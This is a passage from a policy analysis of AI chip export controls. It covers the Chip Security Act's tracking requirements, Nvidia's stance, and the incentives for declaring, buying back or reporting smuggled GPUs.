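The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association and other trade groups had also written to the House Foreign Affairs Committee asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The CAIS Action Fund called this a trap, saying the groups wanted proof that tracking works worldwide while opposing the deployment that would provide it. The June version of the bill includes a 210-day study, which gives the industry part of what it asked for.

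Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former physicist, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an article published November 12, 2026, that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing" but reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not answer the magazine's requests for comment.

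Foster's account is one side's memory of an unrecorded conversation, from someone who wants the bill to pass, but other evidence makes it believable. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country they are in. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The association may still be right that nobody has run such a system on millions of chips in dozens of countries. Foster's account supports only the much weaker claim that the checks are feasible on a cooperative customer's H100.

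### Why holders of smuggled chips will not declare them

None of these records will include many smuggled chips unless their holders come forward, and export enforcement gives them a strong reason not to. Suppose a company holds 300 smuggled H100s worth $9 million and would face a $3 million penalty if caught. If it declares them under present rules, it loses the chips and pays the penalty, for a total loss of $12 million. If it hides them and expects a 10 percent chance of discovery, its expected loss is $1.2 million. Hiding has the lower expected loss unless discovery is certain.

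For a chance of discovery p, chips worth V and a penalty F, a company that cares only about money will declare if:

loss from declaring < p × (V + F)

A promise not to punish holders gives them little reason to declare their chips if officials still seize them. Declaring the chips would cost the company $9 million, so it would come forward only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 75 percent. If it could keep the chips in a monitored facility, and monitoring cost it $1 million, a 10 percent chance would be enough. An amnesty that lets holders keep using their chips under supervision is therefore far more likely to work than one that only waives fines.

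This is hard for Washington to accept, because the export controls are meant to keep these chips out of Chinese hands. Holders in China would also need Beijing to promise to overlook false customs papers, and Washington to promise not to blacklist the companies that came forward. An American president might struggle to make that promise while Congress is tightening the rules, particularly if it covered customers with alleged military ties.

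One compromise would protect buyers who declare their chips from prosecution, but not the brokers and exporters who supplied them. Prosecutors could use a declaration to find the sellers but would promise never to use it against the buyer. Some buyers would still stay silent to protect a supplier they depend on.

An amnesty can also encourage more smuggling, since buyers may expect another amnesty later. Governments could limit the offer to chips that entered China before a certain date, but a serial number shows when a chip was made, not when it crossed a border. A chip made in 2024 and smuggled in 2027 would look eligible unless the holder had to produce dated invoices or machine logs.

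The US tax authorities faced a similar problem with secret foreign bank accounts. In 2009, as the Swiss bank UBS began handing over customers' names, they offered account holders who came forward lower penalties and a way to avoid prosecution. More than 56,000 taxpayers had done so by 2018, paying $11.1 billion. The offer came when the chance of discovery had suddenly risen, which the formula predicts would matter. The equivalent for chips might be China collecting the repair shops' ledgers, followed by a short period for declarations. The comparison is limited because the taxpayers answered to the same government that made the offer.

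### Buying chips back

Governments could pay holders to give up their chips. In the example above, the company would sell if the payment exceeded V − p × (V + F). At a 10 percent chance of discovery, it would want at least $7.8 million, or 87 percent of the chips' value. At 50 percent, it would accept $3 million. A buy-back would therefore work best alongside better detection, which lowers the price holders would accept.

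Buying every smuggled chip would cost about $14 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips and a price of $30,000 each. It would cost more at Chinese black-market prices. An agreement that banned unmonitored use would probably lower the price, because holders could no longer run the chips openly. Before then, governments would pay nearly full value for hardware that its owners want to keep. They would also have to exclude recently made chips from the buyback, or dealers would import more to sell to them.

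Broken chips are a better place to start. Few owners would sell them for scrap value, because repair shops can pay more. If a working A100 sells for $10,000 in China, each repair attempt costs $2,000 and half succeed, a broken one is worth up to $3,000 to a shop. A government that paid slightly more could buy the chip, inspect it and destroy it, replacing an uncertain loss with confirmed destruction. Officials would have to check that the processor and memory were still there, because the offer would also attract people selling boards stripped of both.

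### Paying informants

Rewards for informants raise the chance of discovering hidden chips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases, and Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a similar program for chip smuggling in 2025. A share of the fine would not work very well for a chip inventory, because finding a hidden site may not lead to a fine, especially if a government owns the site. A fixed payment per chip would avoid that problem. At $1,000 a chip, someone who revealed a site with 1,000 chips would earn $1 million.

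A hidden site is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 20 people know and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If only two people know, it is about 10 percent. Rewards for reporting should therefore work well against data centers that involve builders, electricians and technicians, but poorly against two servers in a back room.

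Informants in China would face serious danger if the hidden site belonged to the state. A credible reward program would need anonymous payment and perhaps a way for the informant's family to leave the country. It would also attract false tips, so officials should pay only after inspectors have identified the chips.

Rewards and an amnesty can reinforce each other, because an owner who worries that an employee will report the chips for money has a reason to declare them first. This works only if the declaration arrives before the tip and everyone knows the deadline.

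### Secrecy, security and hoarding

A complete register of chips would be dangerous because it would reveal to rivals how much computing power a company has, and to thieves and foreign militaries where to find it. To reduce this risk, one body could hold the owners' names and another the buildings' addresses, and they could combine the two only for an inspection. Privacy laws are another obstacle, since some countries restrict what data companies can send abroad. The June version of the Chip Security Act directs the Commerce Department to take such laws into account.

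Nvidia's security objection is strongest against features that could disable a chip remotely. 3DTested reports that the company called hardware tracking and off switches a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking in the H20. Timed checks don't need a new circuit or an off switch, and the June version says the Commerce Department need not require either. But any software that answers outside messages still gives attackers something to probe. Distrust may be the larger obstacle in China, where owners could refuse an American update even if independent experts found it safe. Foster plans to propose a licensing system in which advanced chips could not connect without a license, and foreign buyers would find this much harder to accept.

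Early talk of an agreement could enlarge the hidden stock. If companies expect governments to cap or destroy registered chips, unregistered ones become more valuable. Buyers have reacted to announced rules before. In December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled memory just ahead of new export controls. Holders may also ignore an early offer if they expect a more generous amnesty at the signing.

Governments should therefore start keeping records and registering owners before they announce talks. They can justify both measures on ordinary grounds such as theft, tax and export enforcement, without mentioning a treaty. An agreement could then use holdings on a date before the negotiations became public as its baseline, and require owners to explain every change since. If a company moved 5,000 chips to an undeclared warehouse after the news broke, the chips would still be on its earlier list,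 and it would have to account for them. If governments started collecting records only after announcing the talks, there would be no earlier list to check.
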